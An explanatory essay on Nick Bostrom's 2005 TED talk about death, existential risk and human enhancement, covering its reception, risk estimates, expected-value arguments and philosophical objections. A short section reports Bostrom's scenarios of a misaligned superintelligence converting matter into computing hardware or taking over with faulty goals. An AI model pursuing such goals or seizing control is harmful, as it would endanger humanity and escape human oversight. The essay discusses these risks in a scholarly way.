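# Nick Bostrom's 2005 TED talk on humanity's biggest problems

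## The talk, its occasion and its audience

*A philosophical quest for our biggest problems* is a talk of about sixteen and a half minutes that the Swedish-born philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in July 2005 at TEDGlobal, a conference in Oxford. The organisers had asked him to take the long view, and he names what he thinks are humanity's three biggest problems: death; existential risk, by which he means a threat to human survival or to our species' long-term potential; and the fact that life is usually less wonderful than it could be. TED, the American organisation behind the conference, released the recording online two years later.

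Bostrom was then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists studies in philosophy, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence at Gothenburg, physics at Stockholm, and astrophysics and computational neuroscience at King's College London, followed by a doctorate in philosophy at the London School of Economics and two years of lecturing at Yale. As a graduate student he also tried stand-up comedy on the London circuit, and some of the talk's lines, such as "So far, most people who have lived have also died" in the first minute, have a comedian's timing.

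In its listing for the event, TED (2005) describes Bostrom as director of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre for large questions about humanity's prospects. The institute did not open until November 2005, a few months after the talk, as part of a new school endowed by the computer pioneer James Martin. The listing links to the videos, so TED must have written or revised it after the event. Bostrom directed the institute until the university closed it in April 2024.

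Bostrom was also a transhumanist, someone who believes that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing. In 1997 he and David Pearce had founded the World Transhumanist Association to promote the study of such technologies and the ethical and policy questions they raise. He had also published on superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, since his 1998 paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?", but he did not use the word in his Oxford talk.

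Little in the talk would have surprised a reader of Bostrom's papers. He had published a long article on existential risks in 2002, followed in 2003 by "Human Genetic Enhancements" and an article on what is lost by delaying space settlement. "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", about ageing, came out in 2005, the year of the talk. In Oxford he presented these concerns together to an audience most of whom had not read the papers.

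### Oxford, 12–15 July 2005

TED stands for Technology, Entertainment, Design. The conference began in the United States in 1984 and had met every year since 1990 in Monterey, California. TEDGlobal was its first attempt at an international edition, with the slogan "Ideas Big Enough to Change the World". *What's the big idea?*, Cadwalladr's (2005) report for the *Observer*, describes 39 main speakers who each had eighteen minutes to present their ideas to an audience of about 300. Attendance was by invitation only and cost £2,500. Most of the name tags she saw had "President", "CEO" or "Professor" on them.

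About two minutes into the recording, Bostrom told his listeners that he had been talking for three minutes, that roughly 324 people had died in that time, and that this was about as many as were sitting in front of him.

This was a friendly audience for Bostrom, who wanted to change human nature by technical means. In *Big thinkers show the way forward*, their closing report for BBC News, Twist and Anderson (2005) thought that many of the ideas at the conference rested, among other assumptions, on the belief that technology can solve more problems than it creates. They wrote that this belief too often went unquestioned. The organisers had also encouraged boldness. The physicist Deutsch (2005) began his talk by recalling that they had asked the speakers to "go out on a limb, stick our necks out".

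Bostrom said at the start that other speakers had already touched on some of the problems he would discuss, and he named Aubrey de Grey and Martin Rees. De Grey, a Cambridge researcher, hoped to end ageing. Kari Stefansson of the genetics company Decode, who was also in Oxford, thought this could bring about "global catastrophe", according to Cadwalladr. Rees, the Astronomer Royal, had spoken the day before, so Bostrom spoke on 13, 14 or 15 July. Twist (2005), in *A future full of hopes and fears*, reported Rees's warning that a single technology "may empower just one fanatic to trigger a global catastrophe".

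Other speakers also addressed the shortfall in ordinary happiness, though Bostrom did not mention them. The psychologist Dan Gilbert presented his research on happiness, fellow psychologist Barry Schwartz argued that more choice leaves people less satisfied, and the journalist Carl Honoré recommended slowing down. All three took human beings more or less as they are and looked at how they think, choose and live. Bostrom proposed altering human biology, an approach fewer speakers shared.

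The press hardly noticed Bostrom. Neither BBC report mentions him, and Fight Aging!, a blog that campaigns for longer lives, complained in *Aubrey de Grey at TED Global* (2005) that the whole conference had left "very little imprint in the media". Cadwalladr's report in the *Observer* does seem to mention him. Near the start, she recalls chatting to "someone called Nick", who told her that it might be quite simple to keep couples from ever falling out of love, perhaps with a small pill, because "we can already do it with prairie voles". She gives no surname and reports a strong German accent, but Bostrom used the same vole example on stage, so this is almost certainly him.

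### The talk in outline

Bostrom begins with death, which takes about 150,000 people a day, or 56 million a year, with ageing behind roughly two-thirds of the deaths. He suggests that most people cannot see the problem because it is both too familiar and too big, and he compares the knowledge that dies with people to the burning of libraries. He then turns to existential risk, briefly surveying the few existing estimates of the danger in this century. He argues that even a small reduction in the chance of extinction would be worth a very large number of lives, and an astronomical number if future generations count. The rest of the talk concerns the quality of life. He asks his listeners to recall a moment when life was at its best, in love or in creative work, and to ask why it cannot always be like that. Removing illness, cruelty and ignorance would help a great deal, he says, but he also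 wants to add good things, such as longer healthy lives, better minds and deeper relationships, and for that "we would have to change". He responds to the feeling that this is unnatural by pointing to changes people already accept, from clothing and caffeine to anaesthetics and learning to read. He also lists human capacities that could be improved. His last slide shows a small circle, representing the ways of living and experiencing that human biology allows, inside a much larger space of possible ones. He ends by proposing that people slowly and carefully develop the means to explore that space.

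A transcript with timestamps shows how he divided his time:

| Part of the talk | Starts at | Length | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening remarks | 0:24 | 0:25 | 3% |
| Death | 0:49 | 2:33 | 15% |
| Existential risk | 3:22 | 2:39 | 16% |
| Life less wonderful than it could be | 6:01 | 10:55 | 66% |

These shares are a poor guide to how Bostrom ranked the problems. Just before he leaves existential risk, he says that anyone who gives future generations as much weight as our own should focus only on that. He then spends two-thirds of the talk on the remaining problem because, he says, it is "more subtle and perhaps difficult to grasp". Rees's talk on catastrophe the day before and de Grey's place on the programme to speak about ageing probably also influenced how he divided his time.

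### Release, titles and the 2007 chapter

The video first appeared under a different title. TheTVDB (2025), a user-compiled catalogue, lists it as *Humanity's biggest problems aren't what you think they are* and dates its YouTube release to 16 May 2007. The blog swissmiss had posted it under the same title by September of that year, and another site carried it as TED's *Nick Bostrom on Our Biggest Problems*. TED later settled on the present title, which no longer suggests a surprise. That suggestion had misled at least one viewer, who expected a list of the three most likely ways for humanity to die out.

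TED's description of the speaker changed more than the title did. The early biography said that Bostrom specialised in questions such as "What does it mean to be human?" and whether we would choose to live for ever if we could. The later one says he asks how to "optimize our long-term prospects" and whether technological advances will "ultimately destroy us". TED thus presented him as a philosopher of human enhancement in 2007 and as a philosopher of catastrophe ten years later, alongside the same sixteen-minute video. Bostrom's career explains most of this change. He published a bestselling book on superintelligence in 2014 and returned to TED's main stage twice, to speak about machine intelligence and about how civilization could destroy itself. The current short summary of the 2005 talk still fits the older biography, since it mentions altering "the fundamental nature of humanity" but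 not extinction.

*Three Big Problems* (Bostrom and Roache, 2007), a written counterpart to the talk, appeared in the same year as the video. It is a chapter in the fifth volume of *Death and Anti-Death*, a series that Charles Tandy edited for a small press in Palo Alto. Rebecca Roache co-wrote several pieces about enhancement with Bostrom in those years. The chapter and the talk very likely share their argument, since the chapter's title matches the talk's structure and the Future of Humanity Institute's page for the chapter carries the label "Video presentation". But the chapter is not simply a transcript, because it has a second author and runs to nineteen pages, which would ordinarily hold more than twice the talk's words.

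The talk has been translated into Italian, as *Nick Bostrom sui nostri più grandi problemi*, and into Hebrew. In 2022, a Korean blog published the English text with a full translation. The Japanese subtitles translate "existential risk" as the danger of human extinction and define it as a threat to the long-term preservation of the species. They omit the other half of Bostrom's definition, the loss of humanity's potential, so a Japanese viewer would not learn from them that a future in which people survive but never achieve much could also count as an existential catastrophe.

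### Viewers and early reactions

In late April 2024, TED's page for the talk showed 1,046,823 views, up from 1,046,540 about nine days earlier, a gain of roughly 31 a day. The talk has averaged about 170 views a day since May 2007, so most of its audience came in earlier years. The Guardian's *TED isn't a recipe for 'civilisational disaster'* (2014) put the daily total for all TED talks at more than two million.

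Other talks from the same week in Oxford drew far more views. On older copies of TED's pages, *Is this our final century?* (Rees, 2005) has 2,914,928 views and *A roadmap to end aging* (de Grey, 2005) has 4,332,848. The copy of Bostrom's page, which dates from 2015 or later, shows 772,962. The three counts may come from different dates, but even Bostrom's 2024 count is far below the other two. People seem to have been keener to watch a whole talk on ageing or the end of the world than one that treats both briefly and then moves on to something less familiar.

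The count of a million views doesn't measure how many people were still watching at 6:01, when Bostrom reaches the subject he explains at length, or how many thought differently afterwards. Nor does it separate the effect of the talk from that of his other work. Some viewers may well have looked up the video after his 2014 book had already persuaded them.

There are few written reactions to the talk. Most of the argument in the four comments under the swissmiss post is about death. One reader objected that Bostrom had missed death's good effects, arguing that the planet lacks the resources for an ageing and growing population and that humans "aren't meant to live past at most 50". Another also disagreed with him about death but thought existential risk "by far the most significant point raised". The other two defended longer lives, and one of them asked who would do the killing if the old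 must make way for the young. Nobody discussed whether ordinary life falls short of what it could be, although one commenter welcomed "body extensions" as a logical next step for the species.

The talk has had a more lasting use in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. A reading list posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2021, for people who had spent less than a day on Bostrom's work, recommended seven papers and two talks. The TED talk was third on the list, under its old title. The compiler called it "vintage" Bostrom and warned newcomers that some of its rough calculations might look dubious, but defended the method as a way to get within a few orders of magnitude of the truth.

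A more critical response came from LessWrong, a forum where many readers are interested in rationality and the risks of AI. The post *Nick Bostrom's TED talk and setting priorities* dates from before 2013, because one reply refers to a paper Bostrom published that year as unfinished. Its author thought it was a mistake to list existential risk with the other two problems. If humanity fails to defeat death or make life wonderful this century, it can try again in later centuries, but it cannot try again after extinction. Some replies defended the list as an introduction, because an eighteen-minute talk can cover only so much. Another asked whether grouping the problems would still be a mistake for someone who gives no weight to people who do not exist.

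## Existential risk: how likely, how much is at stake, and where AI comes in

Bostrom's definition of existential risk partly supports the LessWrong author's objection, but it also links the three problems more closely than a numbered list suggests.

### What counts as existential

In his Oxford talk, Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of human survival and long-term potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had defined it more exactly, as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks according to whether they affect one person (personal), a group (local) or everyone (global), and whether the victims can recover (endurable) or not (terminal). A car theft is personal and endurable, a fatal crash is personal and terminal, and genocide is local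 and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal.

Bostrom counts both extinction and permanent stagnation as existential disasters. Civilisation might collapse, for example, and the survivors might never get back to present technology, perhaps because their ancestors used up the coal and oil that were easy to reach. A Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not qualify, and neither would a world war with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that calling such horrors endurable does not make them acceptable.

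The difference between the two wordings matters if humans die out and leave thriving successors of another kind, such as intelligent machines. That would be a failure of "human survival", but Earth-originating intelligent life would continue and might fulfil its potential.

The word "potential" also carries a value judgment. Bostrom (2006), in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, lists an oppressive world government that bans the technological enhancement of human capacities as an example of an existential catastrophe. A permanent failure to solve the talk's third problem would therefore be an existential catastrophe too. Someone who thinks human life is good enough as it is would not see the ban itself as a catastrophe.

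Death is also a borderline case. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom leaves open whether the survival of people now alive is a large part of what makes a future desirable. If it is, an eighty-year delay in reaching an otherwise excellent future would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead. He was firmer in a 2006 talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on machine intelligence. In that talk, published as *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (Bostrom, 2007), he said that ageing may kill everyone alive but is not an existential risk, because later generations could still fix it. The LessWrong author makes much the same argument.

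### Four estimates of the danger

In 2002, Bostrom complained that there was more scholarly work on the dung fly than on existential risks. In his 2005 talk, he told the Oxford audience that only four recent studies had tried to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe. They were by the philosopher John Leslie, Martin Rees, Bostrom himself and someone he did not name. Six months later, his 2006 article for the World Economic Forum's annual magazine again listed four authors, this time including Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar. Several of the probability estimates had changed.

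| Author | In the talk, July 2005 | In the article, January 2006 | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | 50% this century | Over 30% | Extinction within 500 years |
| Rees | 50% this century | Even odds at best of survival | Present civilisation, to 2100 |
| Posner | "Significant", no number | "Greater than is commonly supposed" | Several kinds of catastrophe, no number |
| Bostrom | Not below 20% | Not below 25% | Any existential disaster, no period |

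The figure for Leslie is wrong. Leslie (1996), in *The end is nigh*, put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 40%. His book of the same year was slightly more optimistic. Times Higher Education's *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), a review by Ronald Bracewell, quotes him as inclined to put the chance of avoiding extinction for that long "perhaps as high as 70 per cent". If the risk were the same in each century, these figures would mean a chance of roughly 7% to 10% per century. Even if the risk varied between centuries, a total of 30% or 40% over all five would rule out 50% in the first.

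Leslie first put the risk at about 5%, after considering nuclear war, engineered diseases, ozone loss and other dangers. He raised this to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised. Roughly one in ten of all the humans ever born are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, people alive now hold a fairly ordinary place in the sequence of human lives. If it goes on to fill the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one person in ten million will have lived this early. Leslie takes this difference as evidence that humanity will die out soon. The estimate Bostrom cited in Oxford rested mostly on this argument, though he had written in 2002 that applying it to humanity's actual situation would be a mistake.

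Bostrom gives Rees's number and period correctly but misstates the outcome. Rees's book *Our Final Century* gives "our present civilisation on earth" no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. Civilisation could fall without everyone dying, and the survivors might rebuild. The diplomat Crispin Tickell quoted Rees's sentence in a review, *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, and said he had more faith in human ingenuity. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Existential Risk* website later warned readers against misreading Rees's estimate as the odds of human extinction.

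Posner's book was broader still. In *The Big One*, Parson (2007) describes it as a study of four risks, including asteroid impacts, whose worst cases "could end advanced human civilization or worse".

Bostrom's own figure also changed, from 25% in the 2002 paper to 20% on stage, then back to 25%. In the paper, he calls it a "subjective opinion", gives no time period for it and says the best estimate may be considerably higher.

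The four estimates do not measure the same thing, and only Leslie's is specifically for extinction. In Oxford, Bostrom advised taking the figures "with a big grain of salt", but said that everyone who had studied the matter agreed the risk was substantial. He was more careful the next year at the Singularity Summit, where he said the numbers were to some extent "grabbed from a hat" and that people who believe the risk is high are more likely to write books about it. Four authors selected in this way are weak evidence of a consensus, though they show that informed people took the danger seriously.

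Later estimates of the same outcome over the same period tend to be lower than 50% but still differ widely. In an informal poll of experts by the Future of Humanity Institute in 2008, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19%. In a forecasting tournament published in 2025, Ezra Karger and colleagues found a median of 6% among specialists in the risks and 1% among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. They collected those forecasts in 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI.

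*Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, assesses each danger separately and rates the risk from natural hazards as very low. One estimate it reports, based on how long the genus *Homo* has lasted, puts that risk below one in 870,000 a year. Estimates for human-made dangers vary enormously. For engineered diseases, one pair of researchers considered the chance of extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord put it at one in thirty this century. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. Bostrom's view that the main dangers are human-made has held up well, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the total risk.

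### Sixty million lives or 10³²

Bostrom then asked what it would be worth to make extinction one percentage point less likely. He used expected value, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. One percent of six billion people is 60 million, so lowering the risk by one point saves 60 million lives in expectation, counting only people already alive.

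The figure of 60 million assumes that the disaster would come soon. Most of the six billion people alive in 2005 will be dead by 2090, so an extinction in that year would not kill them. Even if the disaster did come soon, 60 million is only slightly more than the 56 million deaths a year that Bostrom had just described. Counting only people alive now, one percentage point of extinction risk is about as bad as thirteen months of ordinary deaths. That is a good reason to make reducing the risk a high priority, as he said, but it hardly makes ordinary death trivial by comparison.

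Reducing existential risk has a much larger benefit if future generations count. Bostrom said that if humanity could eventually settle the Virgo supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, a reduction of one percentage point could be equivalent to saving 10³² lives. This implies 10³⁴ possible lives in total.

"Astronomical Waste", his 2003 article on the cost of delaying space settlement, gives the numbers needed to reach the talk's figure of 10³⁴ lives. It assumes 10¹³ stars in the supercluster and 10¹⁰ people living around each, or 10²³ people at any one time. If each lives for a century, it takes ten trillion years to reach 10³⁴ lives. The article also considers minds running on computers, with room for 10³⁸ lives per century. At that rate humanity would pass 10³⁴ in under four days, so the talk's figure seems to count biological people.

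"Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom's 2013 paper, contains a closer match. It gives 10³⁴ as a lower bound on the *years* of biological human life that the reachable universe could support. One percent of that is 10³² years, or about 10³⁰ lives of a hundred years each. Perhaps Bostrom mistook years for lives, or the mistake was in an earlier version of the estimate. The argument would easily survive the correction. The paper also gives a figure of 10¹⁶ lives over a billion years if people never leave Earth, and one percent of that is still more than ten thousand times the world's population.

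### Does everything else become irrelevant?

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that, for anyone who gives future generations equal weight, "every other moral imperative of philanthropic cost just becomes irrelevant". He had been more cautious in his 2002 paper, where he proposed maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster, a rule he calls Maxipok. He described it there as a rule of thumb at best, since "there clearly are other moral objectives".

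The stronger claim depends on the impersonal view, on which the lives of all possible future people count, even those who will never exist. Many philosophers prefer a person-affecting view, which judges an outcome by what it does to people who exist. On this view, extinction is terrible for those it kills but does not harm people who are never born, because there is nobody to be harmed. The 10³² therefore drops out of the calculation, leaving only the 60 million. James Lenman argued on different grounds in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002) that it does not matter when humanity dies out, as long as it is not very soon.

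The usual reply is that a strict person-affecting view has trouble with future people who *will* exist. Today's policies affect which people meet and when they have children, and so who is born. If we ruin the planet, its later inhabitants may owe their existence to the policies that ruined it, which makes it hard to explain, on a strict version of the view, how we wronged them. Leslie thought that philosophers who dismiss merely possible people were one more threat to human survival, "assuming that anyone listened to philosophers". I doubt either side has a decisive argument, but Bostrom stated his conclusion conditionally, so a listener who rejects the condition can consistently reject the conclusion.

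It also has to be possible to lower the risk on purpose. At the Singularity Summit, Bostrom admitted that "we don't really know" what should be done, and that an idea that seems good can turn out to increase the danger. Asteroids are the encouraging case, since astronomers can track them and might deflect one, but they are among the smallest of the risks. An object a kilometre across hits Earth less than once in 500,000 years, and only a considerably larger one would threaten the species. It is much harder to tell whether a project helps with the bigger dangers. Bostrom proposed starting with research, which is reasonable, but his proposal included no estimate of how much risk the research would remove.

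Bostrom said that "even the tiniest decrease" in existential risk would outweigh any other benefit. He later published the best-known challenge to this kind of reasoning, "Pascal's Mugging" (2009). In it, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. Pascal thinks the promise is almost certainly false, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until, multiplied by the tiny probability Pascal gives it, it is worth more than the wallet, and Pascal hands the wallet over. Expected-value reasoning that leads to this result has gone wrong somewhere, although it is difficult to say which step to reject.

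Defenders of work on existential risk can reply that a danger of 20%, or even 1%, is far more probable than the mugger's promise. People insure their houses against smaller risks. This is a good argument for humanity as a whole to take the problem seriously, but a weaker one for a single donor whose gift might lower the risk by a trillionth, which is the case "the tiniest decrease" describes.

The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned the less obvious assumption that humanity will be safe for a very long time once it gets through the present danger. In "High Risk, Low Reward" (2023), he starts with a simple model in which each century that humanity survives has value *v* and every century carries the same extinction risk *r*. Surviving this century is then worth *v*/*r*. Lowering this century's risk by *d*, without changing the risk in later centuries, gains *d* × *v*/*r*.

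If Bostrom's 20% is read as the risk per century, reducing it by one percentage point gains 0.01/0.20, or 5%, of the value of a single century. If a century contains ten billion lives, that comes to 500 million, far fewer than 10³². The gain is so much smaller because a species facing a 20% risk every century would almost never reach the Virgo supercluster. Bostrom allowed 100 million years for the journey, and the chance of surviving those million centuries has nearly 97,000 zeros after the decimal point.

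Bostrom's defenders answer that the risk will not stay so high. On this "time of perils" view, humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer once it has spread to other worlds or learned to control its technologies. Bostrom offered one possible mechanism in 2002, when he suggested that a superintelligence could help reduce other existential risks. Thorstad accepts that a lasting fall in risk would restore the astronomical value, but he points out that for an even chance of surviving a million centuries, the risk would have to average only about one in 1.4 million per century.

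I find this the most serious objection to the argument in the talk, because it holds even if Bostrom is right about ethics and his pessimism is justified, and it still removes most of the 10³² lives. It does not refute him outright, since someone who gives the time of perils even a 1% chance of being real is left with 10³⁰ lives in expectation. But his argument then depends on a small probability of a vast benefit, which brings back the worry about Pascal's mugger.

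*Nick Bostrom's TED talk and setting priorities* takes the large number more or less at face value and compares it with the 56 million annual deaths. The post considers the counterargument that if humanity conquers death and misery sooner, it can start spreading a better life through the galaxy sooner, and a century's head start might multiply the total. It treats this as doubtful, because probes are slow and would spread outwards as a growing sphere instead of multiplying exponentially. "Astronomical Waste" reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

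Several commenters on the post argued that progress on one of the three problems would help with the others. One thought that people who expected to live for centuries might worry more about the distant future, and another said that a cure for ageing would free resources for work on existential risk. Someone else pointed out that if nobody ever cures ageing, everyone ever born will die, which is at least as many deaths as any extinction could cause, though that comparison leaves out the future lives that extinction would prevent.

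A better reply was that avoiding extinction is only a means. People eventually have to make life good, and a humanity devoted entirely to survival might forget to. Bostrom's definition supports this, since it counts survival without fulfilled potential as a catastrophe. The LessWrong author was right about which problem cannot wait, but the other two still matter, because the future Bostrom hopes to protect is largely one in which people have solved them.

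### Where AI comes in

Bostrom never mentioned AI in his Oxford talk. He said little about what might cause extinction, apart from a passing "if we blow ourselves up". Later he referred to a list of technologies that were "almost certain to be developed sooner or later", but he did not read it out, so the transcript doesn't show whether AI was on it.

His writing from those years is much more explicit. In the 2002 paper, he ranks the possible causes of sudden extinction roughly by probability and puts "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. His example is a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. He also considers a superintelligence that takes over without causing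 extinction and pursues faulty goals, and a small group that uses a superintelligence to impose its values on the world.

Yet in the same paper, Bostrom recommended getting superintelligence early. He argued that humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help with other dangers, for instance by shortening the period in which nanotechnological weapons exist without adequate defences. He has since returned to the question of timing, most recently in a 2026 paper.

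Bostrom still listed AI among the existential risks soon after the Oxford talk. In the 2006 article, he asked what would happen if people built computers that were smarter than humans and could improve themselves. At the Singularity Summit that year, he listed superintelligence second among the causes of sudden extinction. Leslie, one of the four sources in the talk, had warned in 1996 that computers might come to work towards replacing humans. Bostrom's silence about AI in Oxford is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous he thought it was. He discussed existential risk for less than three minutes and used that time to cover its probability and its stakes.

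Ten years later, Bostrom (2015) devoted a whole TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, to AI. He argued that the gap between a dull person and Einstein looks large to us but is tiny on the scale of possible intelligence, and that machines may cross it quickly. Haas (2015), in a summary under the same title for the Future of Life Institute, reports that Bostrom expected superintelligence by 2040 or 2050, but those dates came from a survey about when machines would have an even chance of reaching *human*-level intelligence. Bostrom also reused his 2002 example of a machine given a mathematical problem, which this time turns the planet into a computer. He advised working out how to give such a machine the right values before anyone builds it.

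Copies of TED's pages show 4,632,705 views for the 2015 talk, about six times as many as for the 2005 talk, although the older video had been online eight years longer. The copies may date from different times, but the difference is too large for that to matter much. The 2015 talk's focus on a single subject probably helped, as did the success of Bostrom's book on superintelligence the year before.

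In his next TED talk, *How civilization could destroy itself*, Bostrom (2019) returned to technology in general and compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that invariably destroys the civilisation that discovers it, and nobody knows how to put a ball back. He asked his listeners to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with something as ordinary as a microwave oven. He mentioned artificial general intelligence only as one danger among others, including engineered organisms and swarms of armed drones.

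In the 2019 talk, Bostrom also discussed what to do in more depth than he had in 2005. He considered holding back dangerous technologies, reducing the number of people who would misuse them, surveillance thorough enough to stop an attack in progress, and stronger global governance. He thought the first two had limited potential and was plainly uncomfortable with what the last two might require. Asked how likely humanity was to be doomed, he called himself a "frightened optimist" and did not give another percentage.

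## Death as a problem to be solved

Estimates of existential risk are largely guesswork, but the number of people who die each year is well known. Bostrom's case about death therefore depends less on probabilities than on whether death is bad and whether anyone can do much about it. Bostrom did not set the case out formally in Oxford, but his remarks fit together in five steps:

1. Death harms the people who die, as well as those who mourn them.
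2. It does so on a vast scale.
3. Most people overlook the problem because it is both too familiar and too big.
4. Its largest single cause is ageing, which medicine might learn to treat.
5. Finding a treatment for ageing is therefore urgent.

Bostrom treated the harm of death as obvious and spent most of his time on its scale. His remark about familiarity explains why people might agree with him and still do nothing. But it is not evidence that death is bad, and it does not rebut the view of someone who has thought hard about dying and made peace with it.

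### The figures and the burning libraries

Bostrom's two totals agree, since 56 million deaths a year is about 153,000 a day. His 324 deaths in three minutes also fit that rate, though only about 200 people had died by that point in the talk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses a newer figure of 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. The total has grown because there are more people, even though the death rate has fallen from nearly nine per thousand people a year to fewer than eight.

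He also said that roughly 90% of everyone who has ever lived is dead, which is slightly too low. Scientific American reported an estimate by the demographer Carl Haub that about 106 billion people had been born by 2002 and that 6% of them were still alive. The Population Reference Bureau's *How many people have ever lived on earth* raises the number of births to 117 billion, with nearly 7% of those people alive in 2022. By these estimates, 93% or 94% are dead, though nobody knows much about how many people lived in prehistory.

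Bostrom's claim that ageing causes two-thirds of deaths is harder to check, because doctors seldom record ageing as a cause. They record heart disease, stroke or cancer, which kill the old far more often than the young. The World Health Organization attributed 35 million deaths in 2005, about 60% of the 58 million total, to chronic diseases. Two-thirds is reasonable if it also includes old people who die of infections and falls. Bostrom's figure comes to 37 million deaths a year, which was more than the population of Canada, as he said.

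To convey the loss of knowledge, Bostrom asked his audience to count each person as one book, which he called an underestimate. Natural causes kill 52 million people a year, so by this measure the world loses 52 million volumes. He put the Library of Congress at 18 million volumes, which makes the annual loss about three such libraries. Ageing alone would account for two of them.

The comparison between a death and the loss of a library is weaker than the arithmetic. People still regret the burning of the Library of Alexandria because they believe it held works that existed nowhere else. Much of what a dying person knows, such as a language or how to cook rice, is also known by millions of others, and some people lose most of their knowledge to dementia years before they die. Death does destroy more particular knowledge, such as a carpenter's feel for the work or the memory of a friend whom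 nobody else remembers. That loss is real, but it falls on the living, so it doesn't show that death is bad for the person who dies.

### Epicurus and the missing years

The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death is a problem. He argued that death is "nothing to us", because while we exist it has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. A harm seems to need a victim and a time at which the victim suffers it, and by his argument there is no time at which death harms the person who dies. Epicurus could admit that dying may hurt and that mourners grieve without giving up this conclusion.

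The usual answer is that death harms people by depriving them of good things they would otherwise have had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* presents this as a subtraction:

value of an event for a person = value of her life with the event − value of her life without it

Suppose Hilda dies at 25, after a life worth 250 on some scale of well-being. If she had lived, she would have had 25 more good years, worth another 250, and then five years of mostly suffering, worth −50. Her life would have been worth 450, so the value of her death for her is 250 − 450, or −200. If the missing years had all been agony, the result would be positive and death would have been good for her. The comparison is between whole lives, so it doesn't require a moment at which the dead Hilda is worse off. Even a painless coma does a similar harm if it makes someone miss a delightful week.

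Philosophers still disagree about this. Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, defends an Epicurean view on which death is nothing to us even though pleasure can be good. Rubio (2021) criticizes both the deprivation account and its main rivals. Still, the deprivation account explains why most people think that saving a child's life benefits the child, which Epicurus has trouble explaining.

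The deprivation account supports Bostrom, but it also implies that the 150,000 daily deaths he cites are not equally bad. A woman of 92 who dies of pneumonia would probably have lived only a few more years, much of that time in poor health. She loses decades only if medicine could have made her young again. Lacking a good also doesn't always seem to be a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of genius: most people would be better off as geniuses, yet it seems odd to say that lacking genius harms them. One suggested explanation is that people were never likely to have such goods. If so, the lack of a cure that nobody could have had did not make dying of old age in 1700 a great harm, but such a death becomes a greater harm as a cure comes within reach. Most of the deaths Bostrom counts are from ageing, so how bad they are depends partly on whether ageing is treatable.

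The British philosopher Bernard Williams accepted that an early death is a misfortune but thought it good that people are not immortal. He distinguished desires that give someone a reason to go on living, such as a father's wish to bring up his daughter, from desires that matter only if one is alive anyway, such as the wish for decent food. Williams argued that a person will, given enough time, exhaust the desires that give her life meaning. She then faces endless boredom unless she replaces them with new ones so different that she is no longer the same person.

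Thomas Nagel and others replied that a life with varied, open-ended projects need not become dull. Gradual change is also not the same as death, since people change a great deal between fifteen and seventy and few of them think their teenage self has died.

Even if Williams is right about eternity, his argument does not count against living to 200. Bostrom's list of things people do not want included "involuntary death", so someone tired of life could presumably still choose to die. He later cited a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Old people who value their time that highly when ill would probably value it at least as much if they were well.

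### The dragon

Bostrom's fullest reply to those who defend death is *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), a story about a planet where a giant dragon demands ten thousand people every evening. Over the centuries its appetite grows to a hundred thousand, two-thirds of the 150,000 daily deaths cited in the talk. The victims are always the old. People give up fighting the dragon and organise the deaths instead. The king builds a railway to the dragon's mountain, and scholars study how to make the deliveries run more smoothly. When a tiger kills a farmer, however, the king sends his army to hunt down all 163 tigers in the jungle.

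Engineers eventually propose a missile that could pierce the dragon's scales. The king's adviser on morality objects that a finite lifespan is a blessing and that killing the dragon would undermine human dignity. Then a small boy calls out that the dragon is bad and that he wants his grandmother back, and the public sides with the engineers. Twelve years later the missile kills the dragon, and the king asks why they started so late.

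The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published the fable on 29 April 2005, less than three months before the talk. Bostrom writes in an afterword that the dragon represents ageing and that our situation is "ethically isomorphic" to the one in the story, so we have the same compelling reason to act. He took the adviser's phrases mostly verbatim from real opponents of life extension and cites the American bioethicist Leon Kass.

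The story shows well how people can mistake habit for wisdom, but the analogy is imperfect. The dragon's victims are as vigorous as the young, so each loses a healthy life. Real ageing usually takes much of a person's health before it kills, which makes the death itself a smaller loss but adds years of illness to the harm. The dragon is also an outside enemy, so someone could want it killed and still have doubts about redesigning the human life cycle.

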